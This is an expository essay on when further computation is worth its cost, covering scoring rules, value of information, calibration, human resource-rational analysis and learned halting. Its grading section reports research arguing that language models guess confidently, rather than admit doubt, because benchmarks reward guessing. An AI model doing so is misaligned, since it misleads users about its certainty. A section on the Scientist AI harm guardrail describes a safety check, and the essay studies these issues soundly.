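Let G(p) be the score that a forecaster with credence p expects from an honest report, with higher scores now being better. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, recount a result that John McCarthy published in 1956: a scoring rule is proper exactly when it arises from a convex G, a curve that never bends downwards. The gross value of a computation is

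Σ_r P(r) × G(p_r) − G(p)

For a strictly proper rule, the curve bends upwards everywhere, so the average of the new scores exceeds the old score whenever the credence could change. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) proves the equivalent result for signals, that under any strictly proper rule a signal has positive value if it is at all correlated with the outcome.

For an agent choosing among a few actions, the curve G instead consists of straight pieces joined at kinks, because the expected utility of each action is a straight line in p and the agent takes the action whose line is highest. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* points out that every decision problem gives rise to a proper scoring rule in this way. The rule is usually not strictly proper, because all the credences on one straight piece lead to the same action. A computation that moves the credence only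 within that piece has no value.

Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 30 per cent. The current estimate is 60 per cent, and another weather simulation would move it to 50 or 70 per cent with equal probability. She would take the umbrella either way, so the simulation is worth nothing to her. For a predictor scored by log loss, the same simulation reduces expected loss by 0.021 nats, so the predictor should run it if the penalty for the computation is 0.01 nats.

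A strictly proper score gives a predictor a reason to compute even when nobody's decision depends on the result. But halving the possible change in credence cuts the value of the computation to about a quarter, so even a small penalty on computation makes most small refinements not worth computing.

### Testing a number for primality

By the prime number theorem, about 1 in 13.8 whole numbers near one million is prime. Ruling out multiples of 2, 3 and 5 removes 11 of every 15 numbers. Each remaining number near one million is therefore prime with probability 0.27, and the entropy of that credence is 0.58 nats.

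The predictor can now divide by 7. One in seven of the remaining numbers is a multiple of 7, and if the number is one of these, the predictor reports 0 and loses nothing. Otherwise, its credence rises to 0.27 × 7/6, or 0.32, with an entropy of 0.62 nats. The expected entropy is 6/7 of that, about 0.535, so the division is worth 0.050 nats. The more likely result leaves the predictor less certain than before, so the division is worth doing only because of the one case in seven that settles the question.

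The table gives the value of each division in turn, assuming that the earlier ones found no factor.

| Divide by | Credence before | Credence if no factor found | Value under log loss (nats) | Value under Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.271 | 0.317 | 0.050 | 0.0123 |
| 11 | 0.317 | 0.348 | 0.037 | 0.0100 |
| 13 | 0.348 | 0.377 | 0.035 | 0.0101 |
| 17 | 0.377 | 0.401 | 0.029 | 0.0089 |

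The myopic rule values each step as if the predictor had to answer immediately after it. With a penalty of 0.03 nats per division, a predictor following this rule divides by 7, 11 and 13 and then stops. If none of them divides the number, it reports a probability of 0.38. The predictor finds a factor 28 per cent of the time and performs 2.6 divisions on average. This gains 0.108 nats before a penalty of 0.079, for a net value of 0.029.

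If trial division is the only method available, the myopic rule stops in the right place. Each later division is worth less than 0.03 nats, so the rule would also stop in every state that further divisions could lead to. Hay and colleagues proved that stopping is optimal under this condition. Settling the question could take 162 more divisions, one for each remaining prime below 1,000. The total penalty for those divisions would be 4.86 nats, and only 0.66 nats are left to gain.

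The Brier column shows that returns need not fall at every step. Dividing by 13 is worth slightly more than dividing by 11, because the credence is closer to one half by then.

### Computations that pay only together

Suppose that two hidden bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the answer to a question is yes if exactly one of them is 1 (the *exclusive-or* of the bits). Computing each bit carries a penalty of 0.03 nats. Computing either bit alone leaves the predictor's credence at one half, so the myopic rule gives each computation a value of zero and the predictor computes neither. Computing both moves the credence to 0 or 1, which is worth 0.69 nats, or 0.63 after subtracting the two penalties. The predictor will compute the first bit only if it plans two steps ahead or has learned from experience what such a pair is worth.

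Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, use this example to show that information gain does not always have diminishing returns. The problem is common in mathematics, where a method may produce nothing useful until its last step.

Fermat's primality test is such a method. It raises 2 to the power n − 1 and takes the remainder on division by n. If n is prime, the remainder is 1, and composite numbers near one million almost never give that result. At this size, the test takes 19 squarings and some doublings. The intermediate remainders provide practically no information about whether n is prime, so the myopic rule assigns no value to the first squaring.

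Suppose each squaring carries the same penalty as a division, 0.03 nats, and the doublings carry none. The whole test then carries a penalty of 0.57 nats. For a predictor that has stopped after dividing by 13 with a credence of 0.38, the test is worth nearly 0.66 nats. Dividing by 7, 11 and 13, then running the test if none is a factor, has a net value of about 0.09 nats, three times what the myopic rule achieves.

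Myopic choice is safer when the computations are separate noisy measurements of the same thing. Krause and Guestrin prove that information gain has diminishing returns if the observations are independent once the quantity of interest is known. In that case, repeatedly taking the most informative observation yields a set at least 63 per cent as informative as the best set of the same size. Repeated runs of a random simulation meet this condition, unlike the steps of a proof. The guarantee applies to choosing a fixed number of observations, not to deciding when to stop.

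An agent cannot rely on diminishing returns even under this condition. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) shows that the value of information for decisions can lack them in the simplest models with independent observations, because it may take several observations to justify a change of action. A predictor scored by log loss avoids this difficulty because each partial movement towards the answer improves its score, but it still faces the exclusive-or problem, in which there is no partial movement.

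*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) describes an improvement that takes little computation for diagnostic systems that choose which evidence to gather. When no single observation is worth its cost, the system orders the candidates and evaluates the first two together, then the first three, and so on. If any group is worth its total cost, the system starts with the group's first observation. This method would find the pair in the exclusive-or question. It can miss valuable combinations whose members are far apart in the ordering, because it doesn't examine every possible sequence.

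Exact lookahead is usually infeasible. Krause and Guestrin report that even calculating the entropy that remains after a set of observations is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. This holds even for a class of networks in which ordinary inference is fast. It may therefore be easier for a predictor to answer a question than to calculate the value of thinking about it further.

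### Thresholds

People and programs often use a probability only by comparing it with a threshold. In Bengio and colleagues' 2026 version of Scientist AI, for example, the software around the Predictor includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if, by the Predictor's estimates, releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least α compared with withholding it.

Suppose the estimated probability of harm is 0.0010 if the system withholds the answer, and α is ln 2, so the limit is a doubling of the odds. The guardrail then blocks the answer if the estimated probability of harm after release reaches about 0.0020. One answer has an estimate of 0.0012, which further computation would move to 0.0006 or 0.0018 with equal chance. Another has an estimate of 0.0019, which further computation would move to 0.0015 or 0.0023.

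Measured by log loss, the first computation is worth 0.00016 nats and the second 0.00004. But only the second can change the guardrail's decision, because the guardrail releases the first answer whatever the first computation finds. If that decision is all that matters, further computation is valuable mainly for estimates close enough to the threshold that it could move them across.

Bengio and colleagues keep the guardrail's criteria out of the Predictor's training. They require the training objective to give meaningful weight to safety-relevant queries, but on each query the objective rewards matching the posterior, regardless of the guardrail's threshold. Any extra computation for probabilities near that threshold would have to come from the surrounding software.

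They do suggest a safety margin that such software could use. If the Predictor's error is very probably no more than δ, and its estimate differs from a limit by more than δ, then the exact posterior is very probably on the same side of the limit as the estimate. With a limit of 0.10 and a δ of 0.03, an estimate of 0.05 is far enough from the limit, but an estimate of 0.09 is too close. Computation that reduced δ below 0.01 would settle the second case and make no difference to the first.

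A designer can also choose a scoring rule for the effort it encourages. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents a model by Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg in which an expert must predict whether a biased coin will land heads tomorrow and can pay a fixed amount for each practice flip today. Under every proper rule, the expert does best by reporting its true belief, but the number of flips worth buying depends on the rule. The main results are an index that measures the expected error under each rule and the rule that minimizes this index.

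Li and colleagues consider a single decision about whether to make an effort, with scores that must lie between 0 and 1. They find that a V-shaped G with its lowest point at the forecaster's prior estimate rewards effort most. For the number near one million, such a rule would give a score of 1 for correctly calling it prime, 0.37 for correctly calling it composite, and 0 for a mistake. At a credence of 0.27 the two calls have the same expected score, so any evidence helps in choosing between them. Dividing by 7 raises the expected score by 0.053, over four times the 0.012 gain under the Brier rule.

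However, this rule gives a credence of 0.32 the same score as one of 0.99, because both lead to the call "prime". Li and colleagues note that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule restores a strict incentive to report honestly. The best position for the kink changes when the forecaster works in stages. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) finds that moving the kink away from the prior can strengthen the incentive to continue in later periods.

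### Right-or-wrong grading

Many tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best response to such a test, however unsure the model is. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way, and the tenth could give partial credit for admitting ignorance.

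This kind of grading removes the reward for hedging and changes the value of computation. On a yes-or-no question, the expected score is the larger of p and 1 − p, so a computation has value only if it could change the best guess. For the number near one million, the best guess is "not prime", which is right 73 per cent of the time. Dividing by 7 won't change that guess, whatever the result. The first single division with any value is the one by 43, after every smaller prime has failed to divide the number, so a myopic system would guess without doing any divisions.

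Kalai and colleagues propose stating a *confidence target* t in the question. A correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the model's confidence exceeds t. At a target of 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points.

The penalty for wrong answers makes it more worthwhile to settle a question. Consider a model that is 60 per cent sure of its best answer and can compute until it is certain. Under right-or-wrong grading, guessing earns 0.6 on average, so the computation adds 0.4. With a target of 0.9, guessing would earn −3.0, so the model would do better to abstain and earn nothing, and the computation adds 1. If computing takes half a point off the score, it is worthwhile only with the 0.9 target.

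Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word letter by letter and counted one. The first model's errors are a case of computational uncertainty, since the question contains everything needed to answer it. Kalai and colleagues say models guess in such cases, instead of admitting doubt, because of how they are graded. They argue this from incentives and did not measure the effect by training the same model under different kinds of grading.

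### Epistemic caution

The caution standard of Bengio and colleagues, which penalizes only overconfidence, applies to what a predictor reports when it stops. In its general form, with a tolerance ρ between 0 and 1, a query is a failure if the report Q and the exact posterior P_n satisfy either of these conditions:

Q > 1 − ρ/2 and P_n < 1 − ρ

Q < ρ/2 and P_n > ρ

Suppose ρ is 0.1 and the exact posterior is 0.20. A report of 0.03 fails, because it is below 0.05 while the posterior is above 0.10. A report of 0.06 passes. It would pass even if the posterior were 1, although its log loss would then be 2.8 nats.

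A Predictor is *epistemically cautious* if, for every ρ, the proportion of failures among the queries it receives in use falls to zero as training computation grows. Bengio and colleagues derive this property from the assumption that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on almost all such queries. The property follows because on any failed query its answer differs from the posterior by more than ρ/2.

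For a predictor with a finite budget, caution and calibration can conflict on individual questions. A calibrated predictor that gives 97 per cent to each of a hundred mathematical statements whose exact posteriors are 0 or 1 will be wrong about three of them, and each of those three is a failure of caution at ρ = 0.1. Calibration does limit the number of failures. Statements given a probability above 0.95 are false less than 5 per cent of the time, and those given a probability below 0.05 are true less than 5 per cent of the time, so the predictor's failure rate on settled questions at that tolerance is below 5 per cent.

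### When training produces calibration

The entropy formula gives the true expected loss only for a calibrated predictor, and training on a proper loss does not always produce one. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its outputs would reduce its expected loss under a strictly proper rule. For example, if statements assigned a probability of 0.7 are true only 60 per cent of the time, replacing every 0.7 with 0.6 lowers the loss.

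Training can fail to meet this condition when the model is too simple to relabel its own outputs. In one of their examples, half the cases have the label 0 and a measurement spread evenly from −3 to 1. The other half have the label 1 and a measurement spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression, which can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, is badly miscalibrated even at its lowest log loss. Always answering 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

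For realistic networks, Błasiok and colleagues allow only smooth relabellings and define the *post-processing gap* as the largest reduction in squared loss that any of them can achieve. They prove that the square of a standard measure of calibration error is no larger than this gap. So if no smooth relabelling reduces the squared loss by more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01.

A deep network can carry out a smooth relabelling with a few extra layers, so well-trained networks have probably already made the easy gains from doing so. This inference is heuristic and depends on the loss on new data, which may explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers, trained to fit small datasets exactly, was poorly calibrated.

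Calibration does not show that a predictor has computed enough. If it assigns a 0.27 probability of being prime to every number near one million that has no factor of 2, 3 or 5, it is perfectly calibrated on those numbers without any further division. It can also correctly calculate the value of the next division.

A miscalibrated predictor misjudges how much further computation would reduce its loss. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.05 to each statement in a group of which 25 per cent are true. A further computation would determine whether each statement is true, but is worth running only if it reduces expected loss by more than 0.3 nats. The predictor uses its own credence to estimate this reduction as H(0.05), or 0.20 nats, so it stops. Its actual average loss is 0.79 nats, and the computation would have removed all of it. Overconfidence therefore makes a predictor stop too early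 on the questions where its errors are largest.

Underconfidence makes a predictor compute too much. If it reports 0.50 for statements that are true 5 per cent of the time, it calculates an expected gain of 0.69 nats from settling each one. This exceeds the 0.3-nat threshold, so it does the computation. Relabelling 0.50 as 0.05 would have removed 0.49 nats of the loss without further computation on the individual statements. The remaining 0.20 nats would have been too little to justify computing.

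Some of the best evidence on calibration in language models comes from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped the answers by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models further trained to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated, nor were base models that wrote out their reasoning before answering.

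Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation based on work by Błasiok and colleagues. For training to correct a model's confidence, the model must be able to predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to give each possible answer. It can often do this for a short factual reply, but may not be able to when the answer depends on a long calculation. They prove parts of this account and support its predictions with experiments.

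The formula for the value of computation requires P(r), the probability of each result r, and p_r, the credence that would follow from that result. A model that cannot predict where its reasoning will end up cannot estimate these quantities accurately, even if its immediate answers are well calibrated.

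## The view that people choose how long to think by its expected value

People also have to answer questions they cannot work out exactly, and they have to stop thinking at some point. Some psychologists hold that people stop roughly when more thought would no longer be worth the time and effort. They call their research programme *resource-rational analysis* because it explains a mental process as the best use of limited mental resources. Lieder (2020) derives the idea from bounded optimality, Russell and Subramanian's standard of the best program for a given machine, and treats the human brain as the machine.

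The programme responds to a series of experiments, many of them by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in the 1970s, which found that people systematically violate the laws of logic and probability. Psychologists often explained these *cognitive biases* by saying that people have limited minds and rely on shortcuts. That explanation is hard to test unless it specifies the limits, since many shortcuts would fit the same behaviour. Far fewer shortcuts are possible if people make the best use of their limited resources.

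### The method

An earlier approach, John Anderson's rational analysis, derived the ideal behaviour for a task while assuming as little as possible about the mind's limits. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) propose keeping the definition of the problem largely separate from the resources available for solving it. A theorist can then hold the problem fixed and ask what a mind with more or less time would do. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, divide the work into five steps:

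1. Describe the problem that a mental process solves, and its ideal solution.
2. Assume a set of procedures that the mind could use to approximate this solution, with the cost of the resources they use and the benefit of greater accuracy.
3. Find the procedure in this set that makes the best trade-off between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with people's answers and reaction times.
5. If they differ, revise the assumptions about the problem or the mind's resources and repeat the analysis, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

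The third step selects

h* = the procedure h that maximizes E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)]

Here u is the utility of the judgement or decision that h produces, t is the time it takes, ρ is the amount of mental resources it occupies, and λ is the utility that a unit of those resources could have produced elsewhere in a unit of time. Russell and Wefald's formula also subtracts a penalty for time from an expected benefit, but it values one computation at a time. This formula compares whole procedures, so a person can follow the best one without estimating the value of each computation.

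The best procedure is often simple. Suppose someone choosing among seven gambles wants to win at least $5, and the second gamble's payoffs range from $5.50 to $9.75. She may take it without looking at the other five. Herbert Simon named this strategy *satisficing*. Economists have since shown that it is optimal for certain problems in which information is costly, provided the chooser adapts the standard for "good enough" to the situation.

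### Deciding from one or a few samples

Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes, and asked similar questions about the lengths of films, poems and human lives. The median answers closely matched the best Bayesian predictions. But individual answers varied about as widely as the Bayesian posterior, as if each person had thought of one or two possible baking times and based their answer on those.

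Mozer, Pashler and Homaei showed that a shortcut, in which each person knows only a small sample of cases, could also explain the averages. They regarded this as a rival to the Bayesian account, since two samples are far too few to represent a probability distribution. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, reply that a Bayesian with limited time may do best to draw only two samples.

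Their model concerns choices such as whether to drive to the airport by the bridge or the tunnel. The driver imagines k possible traffic situations, each drawn from her posterior distribution, and takes the route that is better in most of them. Let p be the posterior probability that the better-looking route is right. If all values of p from one half to 1 are equally likely and k is odd, she chooses correctly with an average probability of

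(3k + 5) / (4(k + 2))

The chance of choosing correctly is 67 per cent with one sample and 70 per cent with three. Even unlimited samples would raise it only to 75 per cent, because the traffic remains uncertain. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so the first sample provides two-thirds of the improvement possible from sampling.

Each sample takes time that could go towards another decision. Vul and colleagues therefore maximize the reward per unit of time, which depends on how long acting takes relative to drawing a sample. The table applies their assumptions to someone who makes such decisions for an hour, wins $1 for each correct choice, loses $1 for each mistake, and needs one second per sample.

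| Samples per decision | Correct choices | Hourly winnings if acting takes 5 seconds | Hourly winnings if acting takes 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | 67% | $200 | $57 |
| 3 | 70% | $180 | $63 |
| 5 | 71% | $154 | $62 |

With these payoffs, Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. If mistakes cost nothing, the case for thinking is weaker still. Someone with 100 seconds, who needs one second to act and one to sample, can make 100 guesses and expect $50. Sampling once per decision would leave time for only 50 decisions, worth about $33. In this version acting must take more than three times as long as sampling before even one sample is worthwhile. (The paper puts the threshold at 2, but 3 follows from its assumptions.)

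Vul and colleagues tested two rules that could save time by stopping as soon as the samples clearly favour one option. One rule stops when an option leads by a set margin, and the other stops when either option has a set number of samples in its favour. At their best settings, both rules used about as many samples on average as the fixed number did. With up to 32 options, the best number of samples rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of options. People's reaction times follow the same pattern, which psychologists call the Hick–Hyman law.

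When the answer is a quantity, the best number of samples also depends on the difficulty of the task. Vul and colleagues compare this to throwing a ball of paper into a bin. Careful aim helps from across a room, but it is wasted if the bin is just below the thrower's hand or if the thrower is at the top of the Empire State Building.

The case for very few samples is weaker when the output is a probability. Under the same assumptions, a predictor that draws one sample and reports the result as 0 or 1 has an expected Brier loss of 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from always reporting one half. If the predictor makes the best use of the sample, reporting 2/3 or 1/3, its loss falls to 0.22, and three samples reduce it to 0.20. The lowest possible loss is 0.17. The first sample therefore provides only one-third of the available improvement in the Brier score, compared with two-thirds for choices.

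The model also predicts that people will draw more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this on 25 earlier studies in which participants repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would occur. People in such studies often *probability match*, meaning that if one outcome occurs 70 per cent of the time, they predict it about 70 per cent of the time, although always predicting it would earn more. A person who bases each prediction on a single sample will probability match.

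They defined the stakes as the expected gain from always choosing the likelier outcome instead of matching. At 10 cents for each correct prediction, always choosing a 70 per cent outcome earns 7 cents on average and matching earns 5.8, so the stakes are 1.2 cents. They estimated the number of samples from how strongly participants favoured the likelier outcome. For example, someone who predicts the 70 per cent outcome 84 per cent of the time behaves as if they sample until one outcome leads by two, which takes about 3.4 samples on average.

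Across the 25 studies, the logarithms of the stakes and the estimated number of samples had a correlation of 0.61 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). The correlation is positive, as predicted, but the studies differed in many ways besides the stakes, and nobody observed the samples. Participants who had learned the frequencies better, or who were paying closer attention, would also favour the likelier outcome more strongly.

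The model also assumes that people can draw samples from the correct posterior, each taking a fixed amount of time. Producing even one such sample can require most of the computation, since exact inference is intractable in general.

### Adjusting a first guess

A second model does not assume that correct samples are available from the start. It concerns the *anchoring bias*, the tendency of people's numerical estimates to stay too close to their first guesses. Lieder, Griffiths and their co-workers proposed in 2018 that people may be right to stop thinking when they do, although psychologists had usually taken the bias as evidence that people think too little.

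In their model, a person starts from an initial estimate and repeatedly considers a random change to it. The person accepts or rejects each change with a probability that depends on how plausible the new estimate is. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. After enough steps, each estimate occurs with the probability that Bayesian inference assigns it. Someone who stops earlier gives an answer that still depends on the starting point.

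An example with invented numbers shows why stopping early can be best. Someone estimates how many days Mars takes to orbit the Sun, starting from the Earth's 365, which is 322 days below the true figure of 687. Suppose each adjustment closes a quarter of the remaining gap on average and takes time that the person values as much as a 20-day improvement in accuracy. The first adjustment removes about 80 days of error and the fifth about 25. A sixth would remove only about 19, which is less than the time is worth, so the person should stop after five, with an estimate of about 611 days.

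The person doesn't know the size of the gap, so the number of adjustments has to suit typical questions of this kind. Five adjustments leave 24 per cent of any gap, so someone who started from 100 days would stop at about 548. The difference between 548 and 611 is the anchoring bias. If time were half as valuable, eight adjustments would be best, and the estimate starting from 365 would be only 32 days short.

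According to Lieder and Griffiths, many anchoring biases are consistent with people choosing the number of adjustments that best balances speed and accuracy. Other researchers have used the same kind of step-by-step search to explain biases in judging probabilities and in working out what causes what. But a person who always made five adjustments out of habit would show an anchoring bias too. The theory would have better support if people changed the number of adjustments when time or accuracy became more valuable.

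### Where people stop

The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson proposed that people choose each mental operation by weighing how much it would immediately improve the decision against the time and effort it takes. This applies Russell and Wefald's myopic rule to people. Gabaix, Laibson and two colleagues tested the proposal in 2006. It correctly predicted how people searched for information in a simple task, including how their search fell short of the best possible. It also explained choices among many options with several attributes better than earlier models did.

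Other experiments make some of the steps of a decision visible. In the Mouselab method, a computer screen shows several bets with their payoffs hidden in boxes. Participants click a box to reveal its payoff, so the experimenter can see which information they gather and when they stop.

In 2017, Lieder and colleagues used a computer to derive the best strategies for such a task from its structure and the cost of gathering information. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much likelier than the rest, the program found a strategy that psychologists had not described before. A person using it looks only at each bet's payoff for the most probable outcome and takes the first bet whose payoff is high enough. A later experiment confirmed that people use this strategy specifically in the kind of problem for which it is best. This is stronger evidence for the theory than fitting a model to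 known behaviour, because the theory predicted the strategy before anyone had looked for it.

In related work on planning, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time spent, but their planning steps matched the optimal strategy only about 55 per cent of the time. Both figures can be true if many steps are almost equally good. In that case, a high score shows that people plan efficiently but is much weaker evidence of how they choose what to think about. The theory did correctly predict that people would plan differently in different environments and settle for less as they gathered more information.

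People depart most clearly from the theory in simple perceptual decisions, such as judging whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right. In the standard model, a person adds up the evidence for each side and answers when the difference reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes mistakes rarer but each answer slower. Rafal Bogacz and colleagues calculated in 2006 which threshold earns the most reward per second, and later comparisons found that people gather more evidence than that threshold requires. People therefore think for too long in these tasks, whereas the anchoring experiments seemed to show them thinking too little.

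### Objections and replies

The journal published the 2020 article with commentaries and the authors' response. In one commentary, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus warn that the theory could become meaningless, because "whatever the brain does is constrained by whatever the architecture is". A theorist who is free to choose the constraints can make almost any behaviour look optimal.

In the sampling model with equal rewards and penalties, drawing one sample per decision is optimal if acting takes less than 9 times as long as sampling. Drawing three is optimal if acting takes between 9 and 25 times as long, and drawing five is optimal if it takes between 25 and 49 times as long. If nobody has measured how long a sample takes, someone who draws any of these numbers of samples can count as rational.

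Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs similarly object that theories built on different limits may have little in common, despite the claim to unify them. These theories explain decision-making by limited time, memory by limited storage, and language by the effort of communicating. Bates and his co-authors would use a single limit everywhere, the amount of information that a mental process can carry, and they have applied it to visual memory.

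Lieder and Griffiths answer that a limit on carrying information does not cover limits on how much computation a mind can perform on information it already has. They instead guard against arbitrary costs by asking theorists to measure the costs independently wherever possible. If the costs have to be estimated by fitting the model to behaviour, support for the model should come from predicting other behaviour that it was not designed to explain. They concede that these measurements are difficult and that resource-rational models can be hard to refute in practice. By their standard, the new Mouselab strategy supports the theory more than the account of anchoring does.

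Another objection, from Cvetomir Dimov, is that many of the theory's successful applications depend very little on the mind's actual capacities, so they mostly identify the best procedure for a task. He blames slow progress in measuring those capacities, whose limits are hard to isolate because any experiment involves several mental processes at once. Dimov recommends taking the operations that the theory assumes people can perform, and the resources each one uses, from ACT-R, a computer model of the whole mind that researchers have tested on hundreds of tasks.

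Lieder and Griffiths welcome the suggestion, although they think ACT-R may omit some resources. They also agree with Dimov that assuming optimality can help to identify the mind's limits, since a theorist can ask which limits would make the observed behaviour optimal. This is a legitimate way to generate hypotheses, but the data used to infer those limits cannot also count as evidence that people are optimal.

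Davis and Marcus mainly object that people often make bad decisions when it matters. They cite drunk drivers, people who have died while taking selfies, and parachutists who forgot to pull the ripcord. They add that people can greatly improve their memories with simple tricks, such as imagining the items on a list placed along a familiar route. Ordinary forgetfulness therefore cannot be an unavoidable result of how the brain is built.

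Lieder and Griffiths reply that the theory concerns average performance over all the situations a person is adapted to. Choosing the ideal amount of thought every time would be even harder than choosing the ideal action, so the best achievable mind will sometimes act too impulsively and sometimes deliberate too long. They suggest that human memory may be better suited to problems our ancestors faced, such as finding their way and dealing with other people, than to remembering ten-digit numbers.

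This answers the argument from single blunders, but it doesn't make the theory easier to test, because nobody can observe the full range of situations in which human memory evolved. Matteo Colombo also objects that if people may use shortcuts even to choose their shortcuts, the theory must specify how far behaviour can depart from the optimum before it counts as a mistake. Lieder and Griffiths accept this and propose extending the theory to cover the choice of shortcuts.

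Their most important reply is that they do not claim people are optimal. They write that people "may be far from rational in certain situations", and describe assuming optimality as a method for finding good hypotheses about the mind. They also agree with another commentator, Dobromir Rahnev, that even a long run of successes would prove only that the assumption is useful, not that it is true. The claim that people stop thinking when more thought is no longer worthwhile is therefore stronger than the one its best-known advocates defend.

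### Learning when to stop

People could hardly solve the formula for h* before every decision, since most decisions don't justify the time it would take. Lieder and Griffiths believe that "people never have to directly solve" it, because they can follow good procedures that evolution, childhood development and learning have already produced for most situations. On this account, the expected value of thinking explains why people have their habits of thought, even if they don't calculate it.

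People can learn how much to think by trial and error. A shopper who spends an afternoon comparing every feature of every product may make a slightly better choice. If she notices that comparing prices alone works nearly as well, she will tend to do that next time. Lieder, Griffiths and their co-workers are developing models of this process, which they call *metacognitive reinforcement learning*. Their work suggests that people come closer to resource rationality as they gain experience of a new environment. People also save effort by remembering hypotheses they have worked out and reusing them for related questions, much as in amortized inference.

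This kind of learning works only when people have enough relevant experience and a poor choice of procedure noticeably affects the results. Lieder and Griffiths expect people to reason less accurately about subjects such as astronomy, where most people's mistakes have no practical consequences. They also point out that if many procedures perform almost equally well, adaptation may not produce the best one.

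The same reasoning applies to any system that learns from the results of its own thinking, if its rewards reflect both accuracy and effort. The human evidence makes it plausible that such a system can learn to stop at sensible points, but it does not establish that a trained network will. People have benefited from evolution as well as learning, and thinking takes time that they could use for other things. Efficient stopping also does not show how a system decides to stop, since the three sampling rules produced similar results.

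Strategies that a system learns in this way may not transfer to new conditions. Lieder and Griffiths warn that a memory strategy designed for someone who can hold seven items in mind might be disastrous for someone who can hold only four. A stopping rule learned under one penalty for computation may likewise perform badly under another.

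## The view that a price on computation teaches a network metareasoning

A trained network, like a person, might learn when to stop thinking if its training loss penalizes computation. The argument for this is based on the training objective and doesn't depend on how the network works inside. Since 2016, researchers have built several systems along these lines, although some don't include this penalty.

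### The argument from the objective

Suppose a predictor can run for a variable number of steps N before it reports a probability q for a statement whose truth value is y. Training minimizes

E[loss(q, y) + cN]

Here the loss is a strictly proper scoring rule such as log loss, and c is the *price of computation*, the penalty for each step.

Callaway and colleagues describe a metalevel decision process in which the reward combines the price of computation with the external reward that the agent expects. A predictor's external reward is its score. The training loss is therefore the total reward with its sign reversed, so a network that minimizes the loss maximizes the reward and, by definition, follows an optimal policy. It takes another step whenever the expected benefit of that step, and of continuing optimally afterwards, exceeds the price.

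Real training stops short of the minimum. By a standard identity in reinforcement learning, the excess loss equals the expected sum, over the network's decisions, of how much worse each is than the best decision in the same state. If the excess is 0.01 nats per question, the network can stop on at most 5 per cent of questions when continuing would have gained a net 0.20 nats. But it could make a mistake on every question if each mistake added only 0.01 nats. Training that comes close to the minimum therefore yields behaviour that tracks the value of computation where mistakes would add substantially to the loss, but the network's choices may still be haphazard near the break-even point.

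Training scores complete runs, so it can also avoid the main weakness of the myopic rule. In the exclusive-or question, if training samples a run that computes both hidden bits, that run's score will favour computing both. The network doesn't have to determine in advance why the first bit is worth computing.

The argument assumes that the network can vary its computation, that computation carries a real penalty, that the network has enough capacity, and that optimization succeeds. A fixed-depth network has no stopping decision to learn, so the argument does not apply to it.

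A network that may take up to 50 steps on each question, with no penalty for using them, has no reason to stop at 20, so a limit on each question does not act as a price. A budget shared across many questions does, because a step taken on one question is unavailable for another. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examines training in which the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The reinforced responses resembled the model's thinking mode more than the penalized responses did, and a single training update moved the model towards that mode.

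Capacity matters because a halting signal can depend only on what the network's state represents. If the state contains no information about whether another step would help, the network can't do better than always taking the same number of steps. The program that minimizes the loss is the best one the architecture can express, which Russell and Subramanian call bounded optimal. It may still perform much worse than the best conceivable policy.

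Successful optimization is not guaranteed either, since the deep reinforcement learning system that Callaway and colleagues tested did worse than the myopic rule.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion applies only to the network's behaviour on questions like those in training. Only evidence from inside the network could settle whether it represents the value of its next step.

### Learned halting and exit gates

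An influential early mechanism was Alex Graves's Adaptive Computation Time (2016). A recurrent network repeats its update several times on each input, and after each repetition a small halting unit outputs a number between 0 and 1. The network stops when these numbers add up to nearly 1, and it averages its intermediate results using them as weights. The loss is

prediction loss + τ × (N + R)

where N is the number of repetitions, τ is the price, and R is 1 minus the sum of all the halting numbers before the last. Gradient descent cannot act directly on N, which changes only in whole steps. It can reduce R by raising the earlier halting numbers, and once they add up to nearly 1, the network stops a step sooner. When Graves trained such a network to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time, it took more steps at the spaces between words and at the ends of sentences, where the next character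 is harder to predict. The accuracy of its predictions improved little.

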